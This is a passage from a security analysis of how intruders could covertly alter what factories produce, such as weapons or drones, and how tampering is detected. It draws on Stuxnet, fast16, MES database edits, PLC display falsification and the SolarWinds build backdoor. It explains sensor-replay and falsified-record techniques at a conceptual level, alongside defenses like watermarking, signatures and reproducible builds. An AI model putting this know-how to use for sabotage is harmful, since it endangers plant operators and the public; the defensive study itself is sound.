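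As far as the public record shows, Stuxnet was discovered outside the plant, for reasons unrelated to the centrifuges. The 2007 version could spread only through infected files for the Siemens programming software. The 2009 version copied itself between Windows computers, and its makers later added stolen digital certificates and more exploits for flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. These changes helped it spread but also made it look like malware to anyone who examined it. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported it on 17 June 2010. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

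When the Stuxnet malware was found, nobody knew what it was for. On 6 August Symantec reported that it could hide code on industrial controllers, but the company couldn't say what the code did until a Dutch expert on industrial networks answered its public call for help. With his tips, Symantec worked out that Stuxnet looked for motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, running at between 807 and 1,210 turns per second. Few industrial processes need such speeds, and the United States controls exports of efficient drives that exceed 600 turns per second because they can be used to enrich uranium.

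Iranian officials gave a different account. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organization, said that Iranian vigilance had caught the virus before it did any harm. Days later Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The two statements conflict, and Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran realized that someone was attacking the plant.

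### How much damage it did

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues drew this figure from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Iran removed and replaced about that many centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and colleagues inferred that the machines had broken and suggested Stuxnet as a reasonable explanation.

The trouble was concentrated in one module of 18 cascades, which the IAEA called A26. In June 2009, 12 of its cascades were enriching uranium, but by November only six were. In February 2010 the IAEA reported that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, which is more than the figure of 1,000.

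Normal breakage doesn't easily account for this. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009, and at a breakage rate of 10% a year, it would lose a little over 200 of them in three months. The timing also fits Stuxnet. Symantec dated the first known infection of an organization with a presence in Iran to 23 June 2009, and Salehi said in November 2010 that the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago". The speeds in the code closely match those of the IR-1 as well.

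There are two main reasons to doubt that Stuxnet caused the problems at Natanz in 2009. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for, and the IAEA didn't know what the plant used. Module A26 might also have contained a badly made batch of centrifuges, although they wondered why these would have run for so long before failing. Langner is more cautious still and says that, since nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, the problems could in theory have had another cause.

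By 2013 ISIS was treating it as settled that the second attack had destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade. Its report is mostly about the first attack and gives no new evidence for the claim.

The evidence on the first attack is weaker. ISIS noted that up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed when the plant first started up, close to the 18% it would expect from its analysis of the valve attack. It also found that in 2007, and again from late 2008, Iran fed in more uranium than its output could account for. Some of the excess may have gone into the dump system, which the attack would have caused. ISIS acknowledged that incompetent operation could explain the breakages and called its conclusion preliminary.

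The plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was removing centrifuges. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), an item in a news digest, quotes a draft ISIS report's conclusion that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the buildup of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear program back about two years, but doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. His estimate looks high given the output data, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster.

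### From sabotage to retasking

Stuxnet met four of the six conditions for covert retasking. Software controlled the valves and motor speeds, the code reached the controllers, its makers understood the process, and the interference went unnoticed for a long time. The other two conditions did not apply, because breaking centrifuges required no extra materials or trained staff, and nobody had to collect or use the product.

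At most, Stuxnet may have slightly changed what the plant made. ISIS considered a version of the valve attack in which the pipes at the ends of the cascade stayed open. The 54 connected centrifuges would then have acted as a small, badly proportioned cascade and made a smaller amount of enriched uranium, at a lower level of enrichment.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Langner thinks the malware got in through contractors, who had legitimate access and carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant. Weapons plants also use contractors, so Stuxnet's route to the controllers is the part of the precedent that applies most directly to them.

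Stuxnet's deception is harder to apply to covert production, because it had to work only for short periods. One cycle of the speed attack took about 54 days and interfered with the motors for 65 minutes, less than a tenth of 1% of the time. A factory that secretly built 100 extra drones at Vyrii's pace would need five hours of false records, and the drones would still be there when the records went back to normal. Stuxnet left only broken rotors in the cascade hall, which staff were used to.

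Retasking also requires more precision than Stuxnet's sabotage did. Langner says the slow run had unpredictable effects but a good chance of causing damage. That is enough for a saboteur, but someone who wants usable shells or drones needs nearly every unit to come out right. It's generally easier to push a process outside its working range than to move it to a different setting at which it still works, so retasking would probably take more knowledge than Stuxnet did.

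Even so, building Stuxnet took a lot of knowledge. Symantec estimated that it required five to ten core developers for about six months, along with many other people and a replica of the control equipment. Langner argues that the makers must also have tested it on a working cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave quite differently. The code contained the exact layout of the cascades, and its makers apparently knew things about the motor drives that the IAEA did not.

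All this detail made the attack fragile. According to Langner, almost any change to the configuration of the cascades would have made the overpressure attack useless, or crashed the program in a way that engineers would have noticed. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade. The speed attack began only if the code found at least 33 drives of the right makes, and Iran changed its drive suppliers several times. The attackers also could not remove the code from controllers they had already infected.

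Langner disputes that only a state could do something similar. He argues that the methods are generic, and that ordinary power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment in similar configurations, so an attacker can reuse at one plant what worked at another. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery could also skip the disguise, which he thinks made up most of the cost. That argument is persuasive for sabotage of civilian infrastructure, but it applies much less to covert retasking, which has to stay hidden and so can't skip the disguise.

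IAEA inspectors tracked how many cascades were running and how much uranium went in and came out, and cameras recorded equipment leaving the building. Outsiders could estimate the damage only because of these records, and nothing in the published analyses suggests that Stuxnet altered them.

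## How false readings deceive and what exposes them

A plant's staff mostly see a process through the computers that run it, so an intruder who controls those computers may also control what the staff see. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, kept their own records.

### What an intruder can falsify

An intruder can falsify a sensor reading, the display or record that staff consult, or a calculation that engineers rely on. Suppose the drone plant has an oven that should cure frames at 120°C, and an intruder wants it to run at 110°C without anyone noticing.

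A false sensor reading deceives the controller as well as the staff. If the sensor reports 120°C when the oven is at 110°C, the controller adds no heat and the oven stays too cool. Langner theorized that altered calibration had a similar effect on the relief valves at Natanz by making high pressure look normal.

A false display misleads people but not the controller. The intruder changed the set point to 110°C, so the controller, which receives the true temperature, holds the oven there while the screen and the MES record still show 120°C.

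If an intruder alters the simulation software that engineers use to choose a curing temperature, the engineers may enter the wrong value, such as 110°C, in the recipe themselves before production starts. Every sensor and screen then correctly shows 110°C, and no alarm sounds because the temperature matches the recipe.

Ordinary IT security, such as encryption and authentication, can show that a message came from a particular sensor and wasn't changed on the way, but a sensor in the wrong place or with the wrong calibration will send an authentic message containing a false value. Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa (2017) therefore argue in *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* that a plant also has to check whether its readings are physically plausible.

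### Residual alarms

Engineers already had a way to do this, because they needed to find broken equipment. Software with a model of the process predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the reading that arrives. The difference is called the residual:

residual = actual reading − predicted reading

Rothstein Morris and colleagues use a water tank as an example. In each time step, an open inlet valve adds five liters and an open outlet valve removes three. If the tank holds 40 liters and both valves are open, the model predicts 42. A reading of 42 gives a residual of zero, and a reading of 36 gives −6. A leak, a stuck valve, a faulty sensor or an intruder could cause the −6, and the engineer can't tell which from the residual alone.

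Real readings vary a little even when nothing is wrong, so the alarm needs a threshold. Suppose the oven's residuals, the differences between its readings and the predictions, have a standard deviation of 1°C. If the alarm sounds whenever a reading is more than 3°C above or below the prediction, normal variation will trigger it on about 0.27% of readings. With one reading a minute, that is about four false alarms a day. A threshold of 4°C would cut this to about one every 11 days, but would also let larger falsifications go undetected. Some alarms instead add up small residuals over time, which helps catch readings that are slightly wrong for hours.

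These figures assume an accurate model. Rothstein Morris and colleagues point out that most models are approximations, which can produce many false alarms, and that routine maintenance also makes a process depart from its model. Operators who have investigated dozens of harmless alarms may well stop taking them seriously.

A recording of normal readings can pass this test. CITRIS's *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, the abstract of a research seminar, compares the trick to intruders replaying old security video while they work. An intruder could record an hour of the oven's readings around 120°C and play them back while it runs at 110°C. The model predicts 120°C and the recording supplies values such as 119.4°C and 120.8°C, so the residuals are as small as usual.

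*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) explains that when a process is in a steady state, old readings have the same statistics as current ones, so a test that checks only the statistics cannot tell them apart. An intruder can replay old readings without understanding the process, and 21 seconds of recorded signals were enough for Stuxnet's first attack. The trick depends on the steady state, though, so a recording from a steady oven would look wrong while the oven was warming up for a new batch.

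### Physical watermarking

In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to expose replayed sensor readings. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, and these leave a trace in the readings. A recording contains the trace of old changes but not of the current ones. Engineers call this method physical watermarking.

To see how it works, suppose that any deviation in the oven's temperature halves every minute. Each minute the controller also gives the heater a random nudge that raises or lowers the temperature by a known amount. The predicted deviation from 120°C is then:

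deviation now = ½ × deviation a minute ago + current nudge

The table covers three minutes, starting with the oven at exactly 120°C. The replayed readings were recorded an hour earlier, when the nudges were different.

| Minute | Nudge | Predicted | Genuine reading | Residual | Replayed reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 122 | 122.6 | +0.6 | 118.9 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −3 | 118 | 117.5 | −0.5 | 121.7 | +3.7 |
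| 3 | +1 | 120 | 120.3 | +0.3 | 121.2 | +1.2 |

With a threshold of 3°C, the alarm goes off twice during the replay and never during the genuine readings. The third replayed reading happens to fall close to the prediction, so the alarm has to check many readings in a row.

Larger nudges make a replay easier to catch and the oven harder to keep steady. If the nudges are random with a standard deviation of *s*, they add *s²* ÷ (1 − ½²) to the variance of the temperature, because each one lingers for several minutes. For *s* = 2 that is 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3. A genuine reading's residual still has a variance of 1, since the controller subtracts the effect of its own nudges. A replayed reading's residual contains the effects of both the old nudges and the new ones, so its variance is 1 + 2 × 5.3, or about 11.7. That gives a standard deviation of about 3.4°C, which is above the alarm threshold.

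| Standard deviation of nudges | Chance that one replayed reading triggers the alarm | Standard deviation of oven temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.0°C |
| 1°C | 12% | 1.5°C |
| 2°C | 38% | 2.5°C |

A replay lasting an hour would almost certainly trigger the alarm with nudges of either size, so operators concerned about long replays can use the smaller ones. Even these increase the variation in temperature by half, and a customer buying munitions might object to deliberate variation in how they are made.

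Liu and colleagues treat this trade-off as an optimization problem. The operator sets how much control performance the plant may lose, and the method finds the random signal that best exposes replays within that limit. It also learns the model of the process while the plant runs, since measuring the model in advance is expensive and a large plant changes over time. The team tested the method in simulation. Other designs face the same trade-off, and *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) measures a watermark's efficiency by its detection rate and the loss of control performance.

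*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that Mo and Sinopoli's watermarking detector catches intruders who only eavesdrop on the system but fails against those who can also infer the model of the process. Anyone who retasked a plant could probably infer the model, since retasking also requires knowledge of the process. Watermarking therefore protects better against crude sabotage than against covert retasking.

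The method also relies on the controller and the alarm being uncompromised. Liu and colleagues assume an intruder who can read and replace every sensor signal but has not taken over the computer that generates the nudges or checks the response.

### Comparing instruments

A plant can also check its sensors against one another. The volume of water in a tank should change by inflow minus outflow, and an oven's power use should roughly match its temperature. An intruder who falsifies one reading has to falsify the others to match. Rothstein Morris and colleagues developed their method partly to help designers decide where extra sensors or control logic would make an attack harder.

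The plant has to buy and calibrate those sensors, and the rules that compare their readings must allow for measurement error. If a flow meter is accurate to 1% and 10,000 liters pass through it each day, the rule can't reliably detect a daily loss of less than 100 liters. Small covert changes to production can fall within this margin of error. Adding five drones to an order of 500 would raise the line's electricity use by about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy day on a power meter. Leaks, evaporation and sensors that drift with age also cause false alarms.

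Independent measurement is a stronger check because its data never pass through the systems an intruder may have altered. A technician might measure an oven's temperature with a handheld thermometer and write the result in a notebook.

These checks take working time, and instruments sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. If the thermometer and the oven's sensor each have an error with a standard deviation of 1°C, they will differ by more than 3°C in about 3% of checks. With one check per eight-hour shift, there will be a false alarm about every ten days, and somebody will have to work out which instrument is wrong.

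Occasional checks can also miss short events. Each cycle of Stuxnet's speed attack interfered with the motors once for 15 minutes and once for 50. Handheld speed readings taken every eight hours would have had only about a 13% chance of catching at least one of those periods. The five-hour run needed to make 100 extra drones is easier to catch, since checks every eight hours would have a better than 60% chance of falling within it. But a check would reveal the run only if it measured something that the extra drones changed.

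### fast16 and the second computer

Checking a calculation on another computer seems like an obvious form of independent measurement. Malware called fast16 shows how it can fail.

*fast16*, first published in April 2026 by the US security company SentinelOne, describes fast16 components that date from mid-2005. As a Windows computer loaded certain engineering programs from disk into memory, fast16 altered their instructions, so the programs ran but gave wrong results.

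Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne thinks the purpose was to produce the same errors throughout a facility, because an engineer who repeated a calculation on an unaffected system would have exposed them. The malware did not install itself on computers with any of 18 security products, so a protected machine at the same site would presumably have kept giving correct answers.

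SentinelOne compared fast16's patterns with old software and found three possible targets: LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; a structural engineering program; and a water modeling program. Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, which does similar work. Nobody has confirmed the structural engineering or water modeling programs. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that the malware may have had one more target, which Symantec could not identify.

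The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research. According to Symantec, the tampering began only in simulations of high explosives when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Symantec says uranium reaches that density only when an implosion device compresses it.

The evidence that Iran was the target is weaker. David Albright, whose institute also studied fast16, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium all pointed to Iran, but that he couldn't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Nothing in the code names a country. The suspicion that the United States or an ally wrote fast16 rests partly on a list of drivers from the National Security Agency (NSA), which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The list included fast16 by name, with an instruction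 to operators to ignore it.

The effect on the engineers is unknown. According to Zero Day, fast16 made successful designs look like failures to waste the researchers' time. Symantec leaves open whether the false results suggested success, failure or something odd. When Symantec tested one of the tampering methods, the material appeared more compressed than it should have been, which fits poorly with Zero Day's account.

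The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Fast16 altered only some of the values in a simulation, so related values might no longer have agreed, and Symantec thinks an expert could have spotted this. The attackers also supported a newer version of the simulation software first and added an older one later. Symantec suggests that the engineers had wrongly blamed the new version and gone back to the old one.

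It isn't clear whether the victims ever found the Fast16 malware. A sample reached VirusTotal, a public virus-scanning service, in October 2017, and SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade came across it in 2019. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, needed years and the help of AI to work out its purpose. Fast16 sabotaged research and did not alter any factory's output, but it is direct evidence that an intruder can corrupt engineers' figures before any product exists.

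### Manipulated displays in 2026

A recent campaign against American infrastructure involved false displays and altered control programs. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026, expanded in July), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes intruders who reached PLCs that their owners had connected directly to the internet. The victims included water utilities, energy companies and local governments.

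The intruders copied the controllers' program files, then altered or deleted parts of them and changed the data on operators' displays. Some of these changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered file kept the program's normal functions but added instructions that overrode those for safe operation.

The FBI reports that a few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. It mentions no injuries or destroyed equipment, and doesn't say how much money the victims lost or how long the false displays deceived anyone. The agencies learned of the disruption by working with the victims, which suggests that at least some victims noticed a problem fairly soon.

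This is weak evidence that similar intruders could retask a weapons plant, because the agencies describe the targeting as opportunistic and the aim was disruption. But the site where most of the program kept working is still cause for concern, because the process there could have looked normal to an operator after the intruders had removed its protections.

Several of the agencies' recommendations work because they don't depend on the network. One repeats NIST's advice to leave a controller's key switch in "Run". Staff should check the program first, since the switch would also lock in a malicious one. Another is to keep backups offline and compare the running program with a known good copy. Stuxnet hid its additions when an engineer read a program from an infected workstation, so the comparison can't be trusted if the computer making it is compromised.

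### When one network carries orders and evidence

In many factories, the same network carries instructions to the machines and returns the evidence that the machines followed them. Rothstein Morris and colleagues consider an intruder who controls every sensor signal, or who can rewrite the controller's program, too powerful for their kind of defense. Such an intruder can drive the process to any state unless a separate control stops them. The table shows how each check performs in that situation.

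| Check | What it relies on | If an intruder controls the shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Residual alarm | Honest sensor data and an honest computer | Fails |
| Watermark | Honest controller and alarm, and an intruder who doesn't understand the process | Fails |
| Consistency rule | At least one sensor the intruder can't alter | Works only if such a sensor reports separately |
| Repeating a calculation | A second computer that the intruder can't reach | Fails on the same network |
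| Comparing programs | An offline copy and a clean computer | Works |
| Handheld instrument | A person who keeps the result elsewhere | Works |

The checks that still work are slow and need people, so plants have good reason to automate them, as the electric-aircraft maker is doing with its torque readings. Automation prevents copying errors, but it also removes the independent check.

An independent reading is of limited use without an independent copy of the order. Suppose the intruder changes the oven's recipe in the MES from 120°C to 110°C, and a technician then measures 110°C with a handheld thermometer. The reading matches the recipe on the screen, but comparing it with a signed paper specification would reveal the change. Likewise, an accurate count of 600 drones won't expose a changed order if the screen shows that the customer ordered 600.

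Most of these instruments also measure the manufacturing process, not the product. Loading altered firmware into a drone leaves the oven, the motors and the power bill unchanged. To detect the altered firmware, staff would have to use a separate computer to read the software from a finished drone and compare it with a copy that never passed through the factory's network.

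## Changing orders, recipes and records

An intruder who can edit the instructions in the MES may not need to fake any readings, because machines carry out altered instructions just as they do genuine ones.

### The drill on the Milan line

Maggi and Pogliani tried such an edit on the teaching line in Milan. One station drills a hole in each toy phone case, and the MES database stores the side as a number, 2 for right and 1 for left. The researchers first ran an operator's order for a right-hand hole, and the drill made the hole on the right. They then changed the 2 to a 1 and started the same order again, and the drill made the hole on the left.

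Their imagined intruder had no access to the factory network and could alter only one entry in the database. That was enough, because the MES did not check where its data came from or whether anyone had changed a record. The drill's controller accepted the new number because 1 is also a valid instruction. Maggi and Pogliani blame designers' common assumption that nobody hostile is on the factory network, which leads them to let each machine accept whatever the others send. But plants often share the MES database with office systems such as ERP, so an intruder might reach it from there.

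In a second test, the researchers entered a 5, which matched no operation. The drilling station reported an error and the line stopped. An intruder with access only to the MES can therefore run only the programs already in the machines. That might be enough to switch some drones to another existing model, but not to build a new product.

Accounts differ on whether the researchers also falsified a quality check. Trend Micro's *Experimental analysis of smart factories Part 4*, a column about the same experiment, says they tampered with the camera inspection results and the system passed faulty products. The full paper says only that the attack would work better if an intruder could do this. The paper is more detailed, so it is safer to treat the tampering as untested.

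The researchers altered a web page that the operator display loads, making it show an error for a phone that the line had finished correctly. False rejections could be useful for retasking because a falsely rejected drone leaves the normal flow of goods in working order. Someone would still have to collect it before workers took it apart.

It is unclear how far these results apply to weapons plants. Festo, which assembled the teaching line, also supplied its MES. Commercial products are expensive and hard for researchers to obtain. Maggi and Pogliani argue that the attack would work on any MES that doesn't check its records, but don't say how many commercial products have this flaw. The experiment also demonstrated sabotage rather than retasking, because a hole on the wrong side is a defect that benefits nobody. The same edit could have been retasking if 1 and 2 had stood for two kinds of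 drone.

### Quantities, test limits and serial numbers

The table lists the equivalent entries in the order for 500 drones, with a record outside the MES that might contradict each change.

| Entry | What a change could do | Record that might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The plant builds 600 drones | The motor supplier's invoices |
| Model | 100 drones are another model | The customer's contract |
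| Recipe parameter | Frames cure at a lower temperature | The engineers' signed specification |
| Test limit | Weaker drones pass | The customer's acceptance test |
| Serial number | Two drones carry the same number, or one carries none | The customer's list of numbers received |
| Release decision | Failed drones ship, or good ones go to scrap | A count of the scrap |

An intruder can get drones that should fail through testing by changing a single limit. Suppose the drones' thrust varies with a standard deviation of 3%, and the test rejects any drone more than 5% above or below the target. About 48 of the 500 will fail. If an intruder widens the limit to 10%, only about one drone in 1,000 will fail, so nearly all of those 48 will ship with accurate readings and a pass on their record. The change can be detected because the reject rate drops from almost 10% to nearly zero, but managers may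 be slower to investigate a sudden improvement than a sudden problem.

Rahman and Shafae (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing*, treat any missing or badly designed defense as a weakness, and they count inspection and process monitoring among a factory's defenses. They cite a 2020 study by Elhabashy and colleagues, which found that quality control can fail because staff collect data too rarely or inspect only some of a product's features. For example, a check that only confirms a phone case has a hole would pass a case with the hole on the wrong side.

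Rahman and Shafae's definition covers stolen designs, lower efficiency, disrupted production and tampering with a product's quality. It does not clearly cover a plant that builds good products for the wrong person. Inspection would also miss this, because 100 extra drones of the correct design would pass every test.

### What intruders have done so far

In 2025 the US government warned that attackers were exploiting flaws in DELMIA Apriso, a manufacturing execution system (MES) from the French company Dassault Systèmes. heise online's *Patch status unclear* reports that the German car industry is among its users. Dassault Systèmes had disclosed the first flaw, which could let an outsider run code on the server, in June. On 3 September Ullrich (2025) reported attempts to exploit it in *Exploit Attempts for Dassault DELMIA Apriso. CVE-2025-5086*, but he also found a phrase in the attack code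 that pointed to a vulnerability scanner, a tool that both defenders and attackers use to find weak systems.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5086*. SecurityWeek reported that the agency gave no details of the attacks and did not say whether they involved ransomware. In late October CISA added two more flaws in the same product, one that lets an attacker insert code and one that is a missing authorization check, according to SC Media's *Dassault Apriso flaws added to CISA list of exploited vulnerabilities*. Dassault Systèmes' *CVE-2026-9695* (July 2026) describes another critical flaw, in releases from 2020 to 2026, that could give an attacker privileged access to the server.

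These warnings are good evidence that outsiders can reach a commercial MES, but they don't show what anyone did once inside. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial center, warned in an advisory that a successful attacker could take full control of the application server, disrupt production, steal manufacturing data or spread malware. The advisory doesn't mention altered products, although anyone with full control of an MES server could presumably edit its recipes.

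In attacks on manufacturers whose effects are public, intruders mostly stole data or stopped work. Ransomware halted production at the chipmaker TSMC in 2018. In August 2026, according to Smart Industry's *Hackers exploit PLMs in recent cyberattacks at Shell, GE, Philips*, attackers broke into software that manufacturers use to manage product designs. The ransomware gang Clop claimed to have taken blueprints, diagrams and project plans from 43 companies.

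Ransomware victims include defense suppliers. *Airbus Subsidiary Victim of $2M Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that the Rhysida gang attacked the aerospace manufacturer STELIA and listed customers including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The article infers from the list that the gang also stole those companies' data. The list is weak evidence of that, since a gang seeking a ransom has a reason to exaggerate.

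None of these reports describes a factory that made something different from what its owner ordered. This suggests that retasking is rare among criminal gangs, which earn money by threatening to publish data or keep a plant closed and have little use for altered goods. It is much weaker evidence about states. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) counts 131 incidents in three months, all of which the victims had publicly confirmed, so a plant that never noticed a change to its output could not appear on the list.

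### One system for instructions and records

Businesses often have one person order goods and another sign for the delivery, so that neither can cheat alone. An MES combines similar roles, because it both schedules production and records it. If an intruder changes the quantity from 500 drones to 600, the MES schedules 600 and later records that the line made 600, so an auditor who compares its instructions with its production records will find that they match.

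The ERP system should still hold the original order for 500, so the change would show up when the MES reported 600 finished drones. This check fails if the intruder can change both systems, which is easier when the two share a database.

Purchasing, payroll and customer records offer a further check because outsiders keep copies of many of them, which an intruder inside the factory's network can't edit. The motor supplier knows how many motors it shipped, the bank knows what the plant paid in wages, and the army knows what it ordered. These copies are most useful for detecting changes that take parts and labor, such as a change in quantity or model, and nearly useless for detecting a looser test limit.

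The MES is also less separate from the rest of the business than it used to be. Dassault Systèmes' *What is DELMIA Apriso* advertises modules for quality inspections, labor tracking and warehouse stock as well as production. A manufacturer that buys the whole suite gets more consistent data, but an intruder who controls it could alter orders, hours worked, stock figures and inspection results together.

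A plant can also protect the instructions. Trend Micro recommends access controls, log monitoring and an alert whenever someone changes a value in the database. Such an alert would have flagged the edit to the Milan drill. Staff also change recipes for legitimate reasons, so somebody would have to check each alert against an approved request.

A stronger option is for engineers to sign each recipe digitally and for machines to reject any recipe without a valid signature. Maggi and Pogliani call for this kind of verification of both data and software, but say there is currently no simple way to add it because many factory systems don't support it.

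### Software loaded into the product

A drone's firmware is a recipe that ships with the product. The plant copies the same file onto every unit, so altering that file changes every drone in the order. An intruder could alter it at the factory or earlier, while the developer was producing it.

The closest precedent for secretly altered production is an attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells Orion, a program large organizations use to manage their networks. A build server, in effect the company's production line, turns its programmers' source code into the finished program. Intruders planted malware on this server that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a hidden backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. The programmers' own copy of the code never changed. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual and began sending them to customers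 in March 2020.

SolarWinds later found that the intruders had inserted test code into an October 2019 version of its Orion software, apparently to see whether they could change a build. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an update with the backdoor. The intruders broke further into a small share of them, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools, which it traced to Orion.

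The SolarWinds case closely fits the definition of covert retasking. The company unknowingly made something other than what it intended, the product still worked, and the intruders had a use for it. The intruders needed no materials, tooling or extra staff, and customers installed the altered software themselves. But Orion, the altered product, runs on networks that are usually connected to the internet, so the intruders could contact the backdoor after delivery. An intruder could not contact drones in a crate, and would have to find a way to communicate with them later or decide in advance how they should behave.

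#### Signatures

A digital signature lets a recipient check who approved a file and whether anyone has altered it since. The developer's computer reduces the file to a short number called a hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

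A drone that checks signatures will reject firmware altered after the developer signed it. This would stop an intruder who controls only the station that loads the firmware, provided the drone holds the right public key. If the factory also installs the key, an intruder who controls that step could replace both the key and the firmware. The customer can guard against this by checking the firmware with its own copy of the key.

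Digital signatures did not expose the SolarWinds backdoor because the company signed the software after the build, when the backdoor was already in it. The signatures were valid and correctly identified SolarWinds as the source.

#### Reproducible builds

Someone can detect a change made during the build by building the program again on a separate computer and comparing the two files. If the build is reproducible, the same source code always produces the same file, so any difference is a reason to investigate. A second build of Orion from the programmers' own source code would not have contained the backdoor.

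Most software needs some preparation before separate builds can be compared. Build tools often insert the time or a folder name into the finished program, so two builds of the same code can differ without any tampering. Outsiders also need the source code to make the comparison. A weapons company may not want to share it, but it could run the second build itself, on a server that nobody can reach from the first build server.

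Comparing two builds of the same firmware won't reveal tampering if both include the same altered code. Maggi and Pogliani demonstrated this kind of tampering on a small device that monitors temperature. They altered a library, a package of ready-made code that programmers include in their own. The developer's code was unchanged, but after a while the device began to report false temperatures, which would set off an alarm. Any two developers who built the firmware with that library would get identical copies, both compromised.

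A compiler translates source code into a working program. Malware called XcodeGhost modified the compiler in Apple's Xcode and infected the iPhone apps that developers built with it. Building the same apps with a clean copy of Xcode and comparing the results would have exposed the difference.

Factories use a good deal of software built from third-party libraries. Of 20 automation specialists surveyed by Maggi and Pogliani, nine said their factories used small custom-programmed devices, and only a minority of those nine had a process for assessing the risk. One popular catalog offered more than 7,000 libraries for such devices, and anyone could add to it.

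#### Checks on finished units

Comparing a finished drone's firmware with a reference copy is the last chance to catch a change. How well each check works depends on where the change occurred.

| Where the change happens | Example | Signature | Second build | Reading finished drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a library or compiler | Temperature monitor, XcodeGhost | Misses it | Catches it if the second builder has clean ingredients | Catches it if the reference copy is clean |
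| During the build | SolarWinds | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the reference copy is from a second build |
| On the factory floor | A swapped file at the drone plant | Catches it if the public key is genuine | Misses it | Catches it |

Checking a drone's firmware requires equipment that copies the drone's memory directly, because altered firmware could report the expected version number.

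If every drone has the altered firmware, staff only need to read the firmware on one. If an intruder changed just 25 of the 500, ten drones chosen at random would have a 40% chance of including an altered one, and staff would have to read about 55 for a 95% chance. An army that buys drones by the thousand could check that many, particularly if it tests a sample from each delivery anyway.

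## Changing robot, machine-tool and printer programs

The drilling test in Milan showed that an intruder who can edit only the MES has to choose among programs already on the machines. One who can rewrite the programs has more freedom, limited by the machines, their tools and the material that workers load.

### What a program decides

A program for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool is mainly a list of movements. A desktop 3D printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. Yu, Malawade and Al Faruque (2021) explain in *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing* that each movement line gives the nozzle's next position, its speed and the amount of plastic to release on the way. Other lines set the temperature. A machine tool's program is similar, but it controls a cutter instead of a nozzle and also selects which of the mounted cutters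 to use.

*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (Mahesh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine's controller uses a control loop to keep the tool on its programmed path. The machine therefore follows a false program as precisely as a genuine one.

A programmer can steer a robot arm through a job with a joystick while the controller records the positions, or write the program on a computer with a simulated robot. The arm ends in a tool such as a gripper, a cutter or a welding laser, and the program sets where the tool goes and when it acts. The controller also stores the weight and shape of the object the arm carries, which affect how much force the arm applies.

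| Machine | What the program sets | What people supply | Altered parts it could make without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer | Outer shape, internal structure, speed, temperature | Plastic or metal powder, and finishing work | Any shape that fits the print area, in the material already loaded |
| Machine tool | Cutter path, speed, choice of mounted cutter | The blank, the clamps and the cutters | Any shape inside the blank that the cutters can reach |
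| Robot arm | Path, speed, timing of the gripper or welder | The gripper, the fixtures and the parts in the tray | The same parts, placed or joined differently |

A machine tool can only remove material. If a drone's frame should be 5 mm thick and the blank is 6 mm, an altered program could leave the frame at 6 mm but could not make it 8 mm.

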